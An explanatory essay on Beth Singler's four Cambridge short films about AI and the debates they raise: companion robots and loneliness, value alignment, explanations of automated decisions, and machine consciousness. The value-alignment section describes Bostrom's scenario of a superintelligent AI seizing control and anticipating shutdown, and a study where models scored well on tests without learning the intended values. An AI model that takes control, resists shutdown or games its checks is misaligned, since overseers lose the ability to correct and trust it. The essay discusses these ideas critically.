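# Beth Singler's "in the Machine" films after Pain in the Machine: Friend, Good and Ghost

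## How one film about robot pain became a series of four

The anthropologist Beth Singler and a small Cambridge film company made *Rise of the Machines*, a series of four short documentaries about artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, between 2016 and 2019. The first, *Pain in the Machine*, is about whether robots could, or should, feel pain. *Friend in the Machine* (2017) is about companion robots, which keep people company or help care for them. *Good in the Machine* (2018) is about the ethics of AI, and *Ghost in the Machine* (2019) is about consciousness. All four came out on the University of Cambridge's YouTube channel.

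Singler is a scholar of religion who came to AI through a job advertisement. She took her first degree, in theology and religious studies, at Cambridge, then worked in London from 2002 to 2010 as a freelance script editor while also temping, according to her CV. In a 2020 episode of the Radical AI podcast, *Science Fiction, Science Fact, and AI Consciousness with Beth Singler*, she describes her script work as screenwriting and script development. She then returned to Cambridge and wrote a doctoral thesis on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea that describes some children and adults in terms of evolution and spirituality. She also wrote about Scientology and about Jediism, a religion that borrows from *Star Wars*. The groups she studied were active online, and many took their ideas from science or science fiction, so moving to AI was a smaller change than it might seem.

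### The Faraday project

In February 2016, Singler started a job at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, on a project about "human identity in an age of nearly-human machines". She has said that the project wanted a social scientist who could do fieldwork and was also a geek, and that she told her interviewers she had not worked on AI before but had been reading up. John Wyatt, a medical ethicist who had specialised in the care of newborns, and Peter Robinson, a computer scientist, led the project. Both had a faith background, Singler said that autumn in an interview for the Faraday Institute's *Pain in the Machine* podcast.

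The proposal, which survives as the University of Cambridge's *Human identity in an age of machines*, was to test the hypothesis that better technology and more frequent and intense interactions with intelligent machines are changing how scholars and the public understand what a human being is. It included five research questions.

- What do advances in robotics and AI mean for popular ideas of human nature, as they appear in films, novels and popular culture?
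- What do they mean for Christian and other religious beliefs that humans are unique, and in particular for the Judaeo-Christian belief that humans bear "the image of God"?
- When a machine convincingly simulates human speech and behaviour, does anyone learn something new about humanity, or does it only reinforce a materialist view of what a person is?
- If people come to find companionship, love and meaning in assistive robots, what follows for the care of children and of disabled and elderly people?
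- What ethical and regulatory frameworks suit machines that deal with human beings, and should anyone regulate the creation of human-like robots?

The project team planned to pursue these questions through small group discussions and semi-structured interviews with specialists, including theologians and computer scientists. The proposal contains nothing about making films.

### Pain in the Machine

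The first film came out of Cambridge Shorts, a university scheme that helps early-career researchers make professional short films with local filmmakers. The scheme aimed to pair a researcher in the biomedical sciences with one from the arts, humanities or social sciences. According to a May 2017 University of Cambridge feature on Singler's talk at the Hay Festival, she met Ewan St John Smith, a pharmacologist who leads a research group on pain and the sensory nerves, at a kind of speed-dating event for researchers. At a second event, the two of them met Colin Ramsay and James Uren of Little Dragon Films. Singler's CV dates the £4,000 grant to April 2016, when she had been working on AI for about two months.

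The film lasts 12 minutes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Pain in the machine*, an article released with it. It opens with a woman losing patience with her robot vacuum cleaner and kicking it down the stairs. It then covers how pain works in the human body, whether a machine could have anything comparable, and whether anyone should build such a machine. Motherboard's *Why Robots Need to Feel Pain* quotes two of the experts in the film. Ben Seymour, a neuroscientist, says that some people consider pain the pinnacle of consciousness, though an unpleasant one. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that humans seem to be very complex biological machines, so people might build equally complex machines that could also feel pain. Clips from popular culture appear between the interviews, including one from *The Simpsons* in which a burning robot laments that it can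 feel pain.

In 2017 the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, shortlisted *Pain in the Machine* for its Research in Film Awards. Singler (2017), in *Pain in the Machine shortlisted for AHRC Research in Film Awards*, reported that filmmakers had submitted hundreds of entries across five categories. The film won Best Research Film of the Year that November, along with £2,000 towards the next film. *Friend in the Machine* appeared within two weeks of the ceremony, so the prize money can hardly have paid for much of it.

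### Three more films

The series was planned before the prize. By May 2017, the University of Cambridge had reported that the response to *Pain in the Machine* was good enough for three more films to go ahead, with money from the Faraday Institute. One would cover companion robots, such as those that help care for the elderly. Another would cover value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values people want it to act on, which the announcement described as creating "good robots". The third would cover consciousness and personhood. The finished films kept to those subjects, which are close to the Faraday project's research questions about companionship and care, the ethics of machines, and the nature of a person.

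The later films were meant to follow the format of the first, with a story, clips from science fiction and interviews with experts. Singler and the filmmakers tried to keep each one under about fifteen minutes. By the fourth film, she found it funny that they had to cover the whole of consciousness in that time.

People often call these "Singler's films", but she has objected to that. On the Radical AI podcast, she stressed that they were a team effort and referred listeners to the credits. Singler, a former script editor, said she lacked the skills to produce a film herself but could help create the storyline of each. The credits support her account. Ramsay and Uren produced and directed all four films, according to the University of Cambridge's *Humans and Machines*. A copy of the *Friend in the Machine* video description on Kidibot, a video site, lists Ramsay and Uren as writers and directors,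 Ramsay as producer, and Singler as executive producer. Smith, the pharmacologist, is credited as a researcher on the first film only.

The company changed its name from Little Dragon Films to DragonLight Films partway through the series, and some web pages show both names. In DragonLight Films' *We've rebranded, so what's in a name?*, Ramsay explained that the name changed as the company grew out of a purely freelance model. The "little dragon" was the snake, his Chinese birth animal. Companies House's *Company Overview for DRAGONLIGHT FILMS LIMITED* gives 13 March 2018 as the date of incorporation, but the company was still using the old name that July, in Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films proudly presents third documentary film about AI*. It was using the new name by the launch of *Ghost in the Machine* in March 2019.

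### Who paid

On her website, Singler names four funders for the series: the Faraday Institute; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre; the Economic and Social Research Council, another public funder; and the chip designer Arm. Arm supported *Friend in the Machine* and *Good in the Machine*, and one of its managers is among the experts in the first. Cambridge Network's *DragonLight Films proudly presents fourth documentary film about AI*, the film company's announcement of the fourth film, credits the series only to the Faraday Institute and the Leverhulme Centre.

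Accounts differ on who paid for the first film. The four-funder list, which also appears on the Faraday Institute's *Pain in the Machine* (2016) page, omits the Wellcome Trust, the British medical research charity. But in autumn 2016 Singler told the institute's interviewer that Wellcome had funded the film. The university also credited Wellcome money, which reached the film through Cambridge Shorts, and Singler's CV lists the £4,000 under both Wellcome and Cambridge Shorts. In 2020 she said instead that her institute had funded the film through her project, in collaboration with the university.

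The earlier accounts are probably more reliable, since they were written at the time and one comes from the university that ran the scheme. The later one could still be right, because the Faraday Institute employed Singler while she worked on the film and may have added its own money. The four-funder list probably covers the whole series and was copied onto each film's page.

### Why films

Singler has given several reasons for making the series. The first is that she was new to AI and the films gave her an excuse to ask questions of people who knew more. She had a fan's interest but no technical training and little knowledge of the debates, and she has described the interviews as part of her learning.

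Another reason was how little the public knew about AI. While looking for funding, Singler used to tell a story about a taxi driver who asked what she did for a living. When she said she worked in AI, he thought she meant artificial insemination.

Singler also worried about the people who had heard of AI, because she thought many of them saw it as either a terror or a saviour. She wanted to give them something other than headlines about killer robots. She herself was concerned about what she called the "invisible killer robots", the systems that already make decisions about people's lives without their knowledge. She partly blames science fiction for the two extremes. In 2017 she said that stories need conflict, so the genre depicts utopia or dystopia and misses the complexities in between.

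The films are full of science fiction clips because, as Singler explains in AI and Faith's *Interview with Beth Singler, Cambridge-based researcher on AI and Religion*, some people know AI only through popular images of dangerous robots, so a conversation has to start there. A speaker can use these images to get attention and then criticise them where they mislead. In the 2017 feature, Singler doubted that there were any definitive answers and said that people needed spaces to learn what was happening.

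### Where religion comes in

The pages for the Faraday Institute's three later films, *Friend in the Machine* (2017), *Good in the Machine* (2018) and *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), describe companionship, ethics and consciousness but don't mention God, faith or theology. One might have expected religion to feature prominently, given who employed Singler and what she studies. Of the project's five research questions, only the one about the image of God never got its own film.

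The best evidence for religion on screen is Singler's CV, which describes the series as dealing with "ethical, religious, and social issues around AI" and says that making it involved interviews with theologians and philosophers. Her entry for the AHRC prize, which concerns *Pain in the Machine* specifically, also mentions theologians. She names none of them, though. When the film came out, Singler (2016), in *Pain in the Machine on YouTube*, listed researchers on AI, robotics and pain, along with philosophers, anthropologists, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, but no theologians. Motherboard's article on the film doesn't mention religion either. Perhaps the 2016 list was incomplete, or some interviews never reached the final cut. Perhaps Singler, who was a professor of digital religion in Zurich by the time of the CV, gave more weight to the contributors her new colleagues would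 care about. The CV is good grounds for thinking that theologians took part, but it doesn't show what they argued.

Religion is much easier to find in Singler's research. In the 2017 feature she compared much of what people say about technology to the "eschatological narratives" of Judaism and Christianity, stories about the end of the world that usually include both destruction and rescue. She finds both in talk about AI. She told the futurist Tracey Follows that even a tiny advance makes people online panic about the end of the world and the *Terminator* films. Others expect a superintelligent being that will solve every problem. She complains of the same two extremes in science fiction, so her interest in religion and her case for better public information about AI have more in common than the synopses suggest.

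Singler studies religion without arguing for or against it. She distinguishes her field, religious studies, from theology, which in her experience people tend to pursue from inside a faith. She treats religion as a social and cultural phenomenon, a way communities tell stories about the world, and she studies who tells those stories and what effect they have. She leaves open whether the stories are true, an approach she calls "methodological agnosticism". She does not try to refute even Scientology, though she worries about abuses within religious groups. She takes the same attitude to AI, and describes herself as neither a true believer nor a frightened opponent.

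Two terms from this research are directly relevant to the films. Anthropomorphism is treating a machine as if it had human traits. Singler's example in 2016 was footage, used in *Pain in the Machine*, of engineers shoving prototype Boston Dynamics robots. Nothing in those machines remotely resembles pain, but people who saw the footage responded as though the robots were suffering. Robomorphism, or robomorphisation, is her word for the reverse, treating people as if they were machines. In FUTURES Podcast's *God in the Machine w/ Dr. Beth Singler*, she gave the example of Amazon workers who did not get the breaks they needed and protested with signs that read "I'm not a robot". She thinks anthropomorphism makes robomorphism harder to notice, because the more people think of an AI system as a person, the less attention they pay to the people who work inside it.

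## Friend in the Machine (2017): can a robot be a companion?

*Friend in the Machine* came out on YouTube on 21 November 2017, after screenings in Cambridge that October. The Faraday Institute's synopsis is mostly questions: whether a robot can be a true friend, whether people are lonely enough to consider relationships with machines, what companionship is, and whether a machine can stand in for a human companion. The film company's announcement on Cambridge Network adds the question of how to look after a rapidly ageing population with fewer resources for care.

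A person can answer yes to some of these questions and no to others. Someone who thinks a robot could never be a friend might still want one to remind their mother to take her pills.

The video description, as copied on Kidibot, lists three uses for companion robots: providing company, helping autistic children to communicate, and caring for older people. Paro, a robot seal meant to calm residents of long-term care homes, is an example of the first use, and it works only if people respond to it. A robot that helps autistic children to communicate is meant to lead to human contact, so it succeeds only if a child gets on better with other people afterwards. Much of the care for older people is practical, and a robot can fetch, clean and give reminders without being anyone's friend. The question about true friendship therefore matters most for the first use.

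### The interviewees and Arm

The video description names only one interviewee, Jem Davies, a Fellow at Arm and its general manager for machine learning, and refers to the rest as experts from industry and academia. The Faraday Institute's synopsis and Singler's post about the release don't name anyone. None of these descriptions places John Wyatt or Peter Robinson, who led the Faraday project, in the film.

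Arm also sponsored the film, which the description bills as "produced in association with Arm". Arm licenses processor designs to other companies, so it stood to gain if robots and household devices began to run machine learning. Viewers should know that a company with this commercial interest paid part of the cost, and that one of its managers, Davies, appeared as an expert and is the only one the description names.

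Arm's sponsorship doesn't mean that it shaped the film. The University of Cambridge didn't mention Arm when it announced the film in May 2017, so the subject probably didn't come from the sponsor. Ramsay and Uren wrote and directed the film, and "are we lonely enough?" is an odd question for an advertisement. The terms of the sponsorship don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether Arm could comment on a cut or asked for Davies to take part.

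### What friendship requires

The published descriptions don't include the film's answers, if it has any. Other people have argued about the same questions in print, and many of them start with Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility, of pleasure and of virtue. He considered only friendships of virtue true friendships, because in them each friend cares about the other's well-being and helps the other to grow. The Prindle Institute (2025) argues that chatbots can be useful and pleasant, but that current ones cannot be true friends because they cannot genuinely care about anybody. This argument depends on the lack of care, not the lack of a body, so it applies equally to the robots of 2017.

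A robot's display of affection is much weaker evidence of feeling than a human friend's, because engineers can make a robot display affection whether or not it feels any. It might seem unfair to hold a robot to a higher standard if it does the same things as a human friend, since nobody can look inside a friend's mind either and people judge that a friend cares from what the friend does. But two human friends are the same kind of creature, which gives each good reason to think that similar behaviour in the other has similar feelings behind it.

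The Aristotelian argument therefore seems right about existing machines, but a robot could be worth having without being a friend. Aristotle thought friendships of virtue were rare, and plenty of ordinary human company, such as a chat with a neighbour or a regular card game, would also fail his test. Lonely people still miss that company. The Prindle Institute accepts that one-sided relationships, such as those with pets or celebrities, can be very satisfying.

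A more practical objection is that robot companions may leave people with less real companionship. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, is especially worried about children. In The Ethics Centre's *Making friends with machines*, she warns that machines that simulate empathy may keep children from developing their own, because pretend relationships don't teach them how messy real ones are. She is partly concerned that companies market companion robots to parents as substitute caregivers. Using a robot in therapy with an autistic child for an hour a week is quite different, though the therapist would still want to know whether Turkle is right.

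If robots are like pets, there is less reason to worry that they will replace human relationships. Nickie Charles, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, tells The Open University that people who are close to animals don't necessarily regard them as human. Those bonds often add to relationships with family and friends rather than replace them. However, a dog needs walks, which lead to conversations with other dog owners, whereas a robot can stay indoors. Some owners also say that pets are simpler to get along with than people. That is harmless in an adult with a cat, but Turkle fears something close to it for a child whose main companion is a machine.

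### An older man and his robot

The neuroscientist Tony Prescott (2021) discusses these questions through *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about a retired cat burglar with early dementia. Frank's son, who is concerned and feels guilty, buys him a home robot that can talk, cook, clean and remind him to take his medicine. The idea appals Frank at first, but he gradually finds the robot useful and then good company, and by the end the two have a clear bond.

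If Frank were a real man living alone, both sides would presumably be glad that he was eating properly and taking his pills, but they would disagree about the rest. The case for the robot depends largely on whether it replaced a person. It is strong if Frank would otherwise have spent the day alone, even if the robot's conversation is a pretence. But if he used to have a paid carer who stayed for a cup of tea, he has lost human company, and the robot's housework doesn't make up for that.

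The son may have been visiting partly out of guilt, which the robot could relieve. Suppose he used to come every second Sunday. The worry about substitution was wrong in Frank's case if a year later the son still comes as often, or more often because he no longer has to spend the visit cleaning, but right if he comes only at Christmas. Frank might say he was perfectly content, and a defender of the robot would say that his contentment is what counts, while a critic would ask whether he had just stopped expecting visitors.

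His dementia makes this harder. Early on, Frank may know that the robot is a machine and enjoy it anyway, much as Charles's pet owners know that a dog is not a person. Later he may come to believe that it loves him. Someone else would then have chosen that deception for him, and his enjoyment would do less to justify it.

Whether a robot is a good companion may also depend on how its user reacts when it breaks. Julie Robillard, a neurology researcher at the University of British Columbia, is testing algorithms that adjust how much emotion a care robot expresses. She tells UBC Magazine that people don't engage with a robot that expresses too little, and might come to feel that they can't live without one that expresses too much. Frank's robot would probably be a good companion if he were annoyed for a week when it failed, but a dangerous one if he stopped eating. Robillard's work relies on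 designers being able to influence which of these happens, so the answer may differ from one companion robot to another.

### Singler on attachment

Singler's own comments are mostly about why people become attached to machines. In the 2017 University of Cambridge feature, she said that technology doesn't have to look human for people to develop a relationship with it. Her example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. People drew fan art of it even though it has no face or body. In 2016, the interviewer for the Faraday Institute's podcast remarked that people can give a character even to a rock, and Singler agreed and mentioned a friend's pet rock.

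In that interview she predicted that people would go on inferring feelings in machines, especially in a machine that told them it was in pain, even if nobody could prove whether it had any. She was talking about suffering, but the point also applies to friendship. If she is right, people will grow fond of robots without first settling whether robots can care.

She also said then that anthropomorphism worried her less than a hypothetical future in which robots matched human intelligence and people still treated them as objects. She compared this to the mistreatment of animals, and to the way Western societies had treated cultures they presumed to be less intelligent. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a robot will one day be a true friend. A robot that could really care about Frank would pass Aristotle's test, or come close to it. But it would also have concerns of its own, and Frank's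 son would have treated it as an object by buying it in a shop.

### Companions without bodies

AlphaGo, a program without a body, was a better guide to the next decade than the companion robot. Most AI companions are now phone apps, and at least 200 million people use them, according to Wallop's *How to make friends with AI*. The company behind one of these apps, Replika, reports more than 40 million users, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*.

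The people who use companion machines may not be the ones the film's publicity emphasised. Space Daily's *A survey across 142 countries found that about almost a quarter* (2026) describes a survey that Meta and Gallup published in 2023, in which 24% of people said they felt very or fairly lonely. The loneliest were aged 19 to 29. Loneliness is therefore common enough for companion machines to find users, but old people account for less of it than one might assume.

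In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. In a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries similarly had an AI companion, according to *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026). Most of that group said they could open up to it more easily than to some friends or family members.

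Most young people with AI companions also have a strong in-person friendship. Around 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this correlation doesn't show that AI made them lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to try it, or something else may cause both. For instance, a teenager who has just moved to a new town might be lonelier and also have more empty evenings to spend with a chatbot. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell these explanations apart.

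Interviews give some support to the idea that loneliness comes first. For *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked people who used chatbots for companionship or emotional support when in the day they turned to them. The usual answer was "When I'm alone." But the interviews don't rule out an effect in the other direction, since a person can start using a chatbot out of loneliness and then become lonelier because of it.

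An experiment can provide better evidence, because the researchers decide who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they resumed using AI, the difference in loneliness remained and was, if anything, larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

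The evidence is limited. If giving up AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first one about 3% of the time. The participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and some may have expected to feel better for it. The study was not a trial of AI companions, since 84.4% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity.

Turkle worries that people will accept a machine's affection in place of a person's. The participants in this experiment described a more mundane effect. Without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. A machine may therefore reduce human contact just by being useful. If the same is true of care robots, Frank's could leave him with less company by doing the chores, even if he never came to think of it as a friend. Zhao and colleagues did not test this. Finding out would take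 a similar experiment with isolated older people, some of whom may have nobody else to ask for help.

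## Good in the Machine (2018) and Ghost in the Machine (2019): ethics and consciousness

*Good in the Machine* came out in July 2018, and descriptions of what it covers differ slightly. The Faraday Institute (2018) lists three questions: how to make "good" AI, what it means for a machine to be ethical, and how people can use AI ethically. Australia's Science Channel, which later put the film online, replaces the third question with "who or what is the agent of the machine?" Its description also mentions the origins of human morality, but not religion.

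Suppose a bank trains an AI system on its past loans and uses it to decide who gets new ones. A woman applies and the system rejects her. She might ask whether the system works well, whether the bank should be using it this way, and who refused her. These are separate questions. A bank could use a very accurate system to find desperate people and offer them terrible terms, or a well-meaning bank could buy a bad system from someone else, and in both cases somebody would owe the applicant an answer.

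What it means for a machine to be ethical depends partly on how we use the word. A system that treats every applicant fairly without understanding fairness is ethical in roughly the way that a car with good brakes is safe. We would give a person less credit for behaving well only because someone had built that behavior into them, but the applicant mostly needs to be treated fairly.

The Cambridge Network announcement names three interviewees, Nick Bostrom, Sandra Wachter and Zoubin Ghahramani, and refers to "many others". All three had spoken or published on these questions before the film came out. That work shows what they thought at the time, but the filmmakers may have used different material from the interviews.

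### Value alignment

Value alignment, or getting an AI system to act on the values people want, is hard even at the bank. If the bank sets its system to minimise defaults, the safest policy is to lend to people who hardly need the money. If it sets the system to maximise profit, the system may rate people who pay late as the best customers, because they pay fees. Both systems work correctly, but the measure the bank chose leaves out some of what it wanted.

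AI systems that learn from past decisions also learn the prejudices in them. Singler told Radical AI that relying on biased or outdated data keeps organisations repeating the same patterns, especially if they assume the computer's yes-or-no answers are always right.

According to Cambridge Network, the film is about trying to give machines "our shared human values". Finding shared values is difficult, since the bank and the applicant want different things from the system. Singler gives an example from the AI field. A large research conference, then called NIPS, surveyed its members about whether the name bothered them. By her account, the majority, mostly older white men, were happy with it, while younger members, women and people from ethnic minorities were not. The organisers had to go against the survey to change the name, whereas a system that had learned its values from the survey would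 have kept it.

Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, worries about the same gap between goal and value in a system far more capable than any person. In Amara's subtitles of his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, his argument starts from a definition of intelligence as a process that steers the future into a particular set of configurations. The definition doesn't specify which configurations, so a system could be extremely intelligent and have a goal that no human would find worthwhile.

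Bostrom's example is an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's facial muscles, because this is more effective. Bostrom called this a cartoon example, but his serious point was that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser should make sure its goal includes everything they care about.

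He didn't think anyone could write all of that down, and called spelling it out in a programming language "beyond hopeless". He wanted an AI that would use its intelligence to learn what people value, and that would be motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicted people would approve of. Its values would also have to match ours in situations nobody had tested. The loan system faces both difficulties on a smaller scale. If it learned to please the bank's managers, it would have learned the managers' values, and if it learned during a boom, nobody would know how it would behave in a recession.

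Developers can now give an AI system its values in ordinary prose, which Bostrom's talk did not consider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes replacing a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first and ethics second, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this order because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so the company evidently doesn't think it has solved value alignment.

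Explanations do seem to help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits. This is another example of the recession problem, in which a system can learn to do well where someone is checking without learning what the checker cared about.

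### Explaining a refusal

Even a well-designed loan system could reject an applicant without explanation. Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, worked on what a bank should tell applicants it rejects.

In 2017 the European Union's new data protection law, the GDPR, was about to take effect, and many people believed it would give everyone a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, argued that it would not. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that although no single provision has that label, the right isn't "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information". In effect, they disagreed about whether a bank could describe its system only in general terms or had to tell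 an applicant why it refused her.

Wachter thought people should get explanations whether or not the law required them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) pointed out that a modern system may contain millions of interconnected variables, which are extremely hard to explain to a layperson, and that companies have reasons to keep them secret. They proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 and would have offered it if she had earned £45,000.

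The general form is that the system returned a score *p* because certain variables had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on, and would have returned *p′* if those values had been *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on, with all other variables constant. An ideal explanation changes as little as possible, describing what philosophers call the closest possible world in which she gets the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change before she applies again.

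A counterfactual explanation can accurately describe a system that is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. For a lending system that did the same, "If you had been born in early January, you would have got the loan" could be an accurate explanation, and it would give the applicant good reason to complain.

The weakness is that the bank may have several explanations to choose from. An extra £15,000 a year might have got her the loan, but so might a different postcode. If the postcode is a proxy for race, the bank would much rather talk about her income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set of explanations, but this would help only if someone other than the bank has a say in which ones go into the letter. They also recognise that income rarely changes by itself. A raise of that size may require a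 different career, so they suggest calculating the two together.

The law has since moved towards Selbst and Powles on whether people have a right to an explanation, and towards Wachter on how to explain a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask how a company actually used their data, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate answer. It suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

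Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering, was more concerned with what a system should disclose about its reliability. He said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2016 University of Cambridge article, that trust would be less of an issue if people could see how machines reached their decisions, and that machines should report when they are unsure. His group had built the Automatic Statistician, which looks for patterns in data and reports a level of confidence in its predictions. His colleague Adrian Weller wanted systems to detect when their surroundings had changed, and to raise an alert or switch to a safety mode if they could no longer work reliably.

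At the bank, this would mean that a person reviews a self-employed beekeeper's application if the system has processed only two beekeepers' applications before. It would help less when the system rejects an applicant unfairly but with high confidence.

Ghahramani was also deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre, which helped fund the series. This is a smaller concern than Arm's involvement because a research centre has less to gain from a film, but the filmmakers did choose some experts who already had ties to the project.

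### Who refused the loan?

The applicant could blame the developer who built the system, the bank that bought it, the executive who decided how much risk to accept, or the clerk who sent the letter. She could also blame the system, but it can't apologise sincerely, pay compensation or lose its job.

In 2017 Singler told the University of Cambridge that people needed frameworks for discussing the implications of AI, and cited an EU proposal on rights for "electronic persons" as one example. In 2020 she told Radical AI that some academics think talk of robot personhood distracts people from the responsibilities of the corporations that use robots and AI, which she called a fair comment.

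The loan case supports them. If the system were a legal person, the bank could tell the applicant to complain to the system, which has no money. Lawmakers could require the bank to provide the money, but then she might as well complain to the bank.

It is harder to know what to do when nobody intended the rule the system learned. The developer can blame the bank's data, the bank can blame the developer's model, and the clerk can say the screen just showed a red box. They may all be telling the truth, but the bank chose to use the system, makes money from it and can switch it off, so it should normally answer to her first and then argue with the developer. Not knowing how the system works is a poor excuse, just as dog owners are responsible for what their dogs do even though they can't know what the dogs are thinking.

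Banks might try to avoid the problem by having a person approve the machine's decisions. Wachter and colleagues noted that any GDPR right to explanation would cover only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A clerk who approved three hundred refusals a day would technically be making those decisions, so the right would not cover them. Wachter and colleagues wanted applicants to get explanations in these cases too.

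### Bostrom and Wachter in one film

Bostrom discussed a problem with machines that didn't exist in 2018, while Wachter's concerned machines that were already being used to turn people down. People who care about one problem often think the other gets too much attention. Singler has some sympathy with this, and told Radical AI that if people focus too much on *Terminator* stories, they miss the use of AI in parole decisions, where systems draw on biased data and people's facial features. But Bostrom made a similar complaint in his talk, objecting to the pictures that newspapers put on every article about the future of AI and asking his audience to forget about vivid Hollywood scenarios.

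They differ more on whether mistakes can be corrected. An explanation after the fact is a decent remedy for a refused loan, because the applicant can contest the decision or apply again next year, and the bank can fix its system in the meantime. It would be almost no use against a machine that had already taken over. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent machine would anticipate attempts to switch it off, so he wanted as much of the control problem as possible solved in advance.

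These problems look much closer together in time now that a company writes rules about human oversight into a commercial product. In 2018 it was easy to see them as problems for different generations. Bostrom had reported a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group surveyed.

### Ghost in the Machine

*Ghost in the Machine* followed in March 2019. The Faraday Institute (2019) describes it as a short film about what consciousness is, whether AI could ever have it, whether anyone could prove that it did, and what this would mean for society. Cambridge Network adds the questions of whether machines that "think like us" should be free and what would happen if people merged their consciousness with machines. It lists the interviewees as Murray Shanahan, Anders Sandberg, Karina Vold and "many more". The film is unrelated to Valerie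 Veatch's 2026 feature documentary of the same name, which traces AI back to eugenics, according to Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*.

Singler told Radical AI that the team never felt comfortable saying the question of consciousness had a solution, and that she doubted it could have one. No other statement on record about the three later films comes as close to an answer.

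Consciousness here means having experiences, such as feeling pain, and is distinct from intelligence. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, said in a Cambridge debate that he didn't think superintelligence required consciousness. If he is right, Bostrom's machine could be dangerous without feeling anything.

As an anthropologist, Singler looked at how people talk about the subject. They usually separate mind from body, and often introduce the idea with "in the West we believe", as if people in "the East" all thought otherwise. She was suspicious of the underlying assumption that people who make this separation are more rational.

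### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Shanahan's opponent in that debate was the philosopher Tim Crane. Gayne reported on it for the student newspaper *Varsity* in *Can we make machines that feel?* Shanahan had been the science adviser on *Ex Machina*, a 2015 film in which a programmer evaluates a humanoid robot called Ava. He proposed judging machines by what he called the Garland Test, after the film's director. In the Turing test, a judge doesn't know whether they are talking to a machine. In the Garland Test, the judge can see that Ava is a robot, and the question is whether they still feel she is conscious.

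Crane replied that both tests show only whether a machine can fool us. The Boston Dynamics footage in *Pain in the Machine* supports his point, since people pitied those machines while knowing they were robots, and so by a generous standard the robots had passed.

Chatbots make this worse because they learn from human writing, which often describes feelings. A chatbot could therefore describe loneliness well whether or not it had ever been lonely, so its description is poor evidence either way.

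Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction, since a conscious machine might fail every test that humans devised by looking at themselves. Shanahan showed the audience part of a scene that the filmmakers had cut, which makes clear that Ava experiences the world in a completely alien way. He suggested that conscious AI might be "conscious exotica", perhaps with a greater capacity for consciousness than ours.

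A student in the audience objected that nobody can confirm another human's consciousness either. But as with friendship, two humans have more evidence than behaviour alone, because they are the same kind of creature.

Crane accepted that artificial consciousness was possible in principle, by building a human being, but thought AI research was not doing this and should not. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had written about a similar idea, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular brain. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), he proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly, so a simulated mouse would get the same consideration as a real one. This rule is sensible when there is an original, but a chatbot doesn't have one, because it imitates what people write rather than how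 their brains work.

Researchers still have not settled whether machines can be conscious. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, co-wrote a report in November 2024 that described AI consciousness as a realistic possibility in the near future. According to the BBC, he has also put the chance that chatbots are already conscious at 15%. One of his reasons is that nobody knows exactly how these systems work, which Shanahan finds worrying. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't favour 15% over 2% or 40%. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues for agnosticism about whether artificial consciousness is even possible, and has worked on how to handle the moral risks in the meantime. Agnosticism seems the better position, though AI companies that adopt it would still have to decide how to treat their models.

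### Freedom and merging

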